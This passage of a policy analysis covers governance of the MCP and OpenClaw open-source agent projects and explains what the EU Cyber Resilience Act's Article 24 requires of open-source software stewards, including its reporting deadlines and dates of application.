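Both projects could reduce these risks without removing their leaders. MCP's maintainers could adopt a limit like Agent Name Service's and require the two Lead Maintainers to have different employers. A limit would sometimes exclude a good candidate, so a grace period after a job change would be sensible. OpenClaw's board could publish its bylaws and require any default that favours OpenAI's models to be approved by a maintainer OpenAI does not pay. Steinberger could still make nearly all the decisions.

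### What European law asks of a steward

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software sold in the EU. It places the heaviest duties on manufacturers, the companies that put products on the market, and lighter duties on "open-source software stewards". The Act defines a steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for developing specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures that they remain viable.

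Article 24 of the Act gives a steward three duties:

- It must write down and follow a security policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities.
- It must cooperate with the authorities and show them that policy if they ask.
- It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, to the extent that it takes part in developing the product. It must also report severe security incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, such as a build server.

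The first warning is due within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, a final report follows within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Authorities can require a steward to correct a failure but cannot fine the steward under the Act.

The Act's reporting rules, in Article 14, have applied to manufacturers since 11 September 2026. Article 24, which extends those rules to stewards, applies from 11 December 2027, as do most of the Act's other provisions. Read literally, the Act therefore places no binding duty on stewards until then. But a regulator might read the two articles together, so a steward that wants to be safe should prepare to report now.

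Both foundations appear to have a good case for steward status. The OpenClaw Foundation is a non-profit that pays engineers to maintain a program that companies such as Microsoft build products on. The Linux Foundation, or its company LF Projects, supports MCP's official SDKs in a similar way, although it would have to work out which legal entity is the steward. The steward's duties would cover the SDKs but probably not the specification, because it is a document rather than software.

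Neither foundation claimed the legal status when it launched. The OpenClaw Foundation calls itself a "neutral steward" in its announcement, but it uses "steward" in the ordinary sense and doesn't mention the Act. MCP's governance document doesn't mention the Act either.

Companies that build on OpenClaw have heavier duties than the foundation. If Microsoft sells an OpenClaw-based agent in the EU, Microsoft is the manufacturer. From December 2027, it will have to check the components it uses with due care and report any vulnerabilities it finds in them to their maintainers. This gives large companies a reason to pay for security work upstream, which would help everyone who installs the same code but would also mean that more of the maintainers work for those companies.

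The duties would be most useful after a compromise. If someone stole OpenClaw's release credentials from a server the foundation runs, the authorities should hear about it within a day. The duties would help less with the dispute over MCP's local servers, because the Act requires a policy for handling vulnerabilities but does not make a maintainer agree that a particular behaviour counts as a vulnerability. The duties also do not limit who may change a default, appoint a maintainer or refuse a skill.
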